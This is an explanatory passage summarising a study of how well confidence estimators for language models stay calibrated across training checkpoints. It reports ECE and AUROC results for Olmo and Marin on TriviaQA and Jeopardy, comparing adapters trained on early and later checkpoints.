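Exactly one of the two answers is correct, so Wang and colleagues adjust the confidences to add up to 1. If the checkpoints' confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that only the first is right is proportional to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is proportional to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives adjusted confidences of 0.73 and 0.27.

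These are the results for the smaller Olmo model on TriviaQA:

| Source of confidence | ECE, full test | AUROC, full test | AUROC, contrast set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 0.069 | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Same, with a correction curve from early checkpoints | Below 0.02 | 0.884 | 0.734 |
| Adapter trained on early checkpoints | 0.032 | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| Adapter trained on the later checkpoints | 0.032 | 0.890 | 0.795 |

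The correction curve nearly eliminated ECE on the full test but did not change the contrast-set AUROC. Even 0.733 is a modest score, because always choosing the later checkpoint scores 0.627. An estimator can therefore be almost perfectly calibrated overall and still be poor at detecting which facts the model has gained or lost.

The adapters did not always stay calibrated, even on the full test. For Marin on Jeopardy questions, an adapter trained on early checkpoints had an ECE of 0.129 on later checkpoints, compared with 0.027 for an adapter trained on the later checkpoints. A developer who tracked calibration with the old adapter could mistake the adapter's worse calibration for a change in the model.

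Using an estimator on earlier checkpoints is even riskier. An adapter trained at 10% of Olmo's pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, while one trained on the final checkpoint had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. If a developer trained an estimator on the finished model and ran it on old checkpoints, confidence would seem to become more informative during training partly because later checkpoints are more similar to the finished model.

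Training one adapter on several checkpoints helps somewhat. For Marin on TriviaQA, it raised the contrast-set AUROC from 0.64 to 0.81. Most of that improvement seems to come from the adapter learning that later checkpoints are right more often. When questions gained and questions lost were weighted equally, the correct answer had the higher confidence about 61% of the time with or without multi-checkpoint training.

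To track the model's own calibration, a developer should compute confidence directly from each checkpoint's probabilities and refit any temperature or correction curve at every checkpoint.
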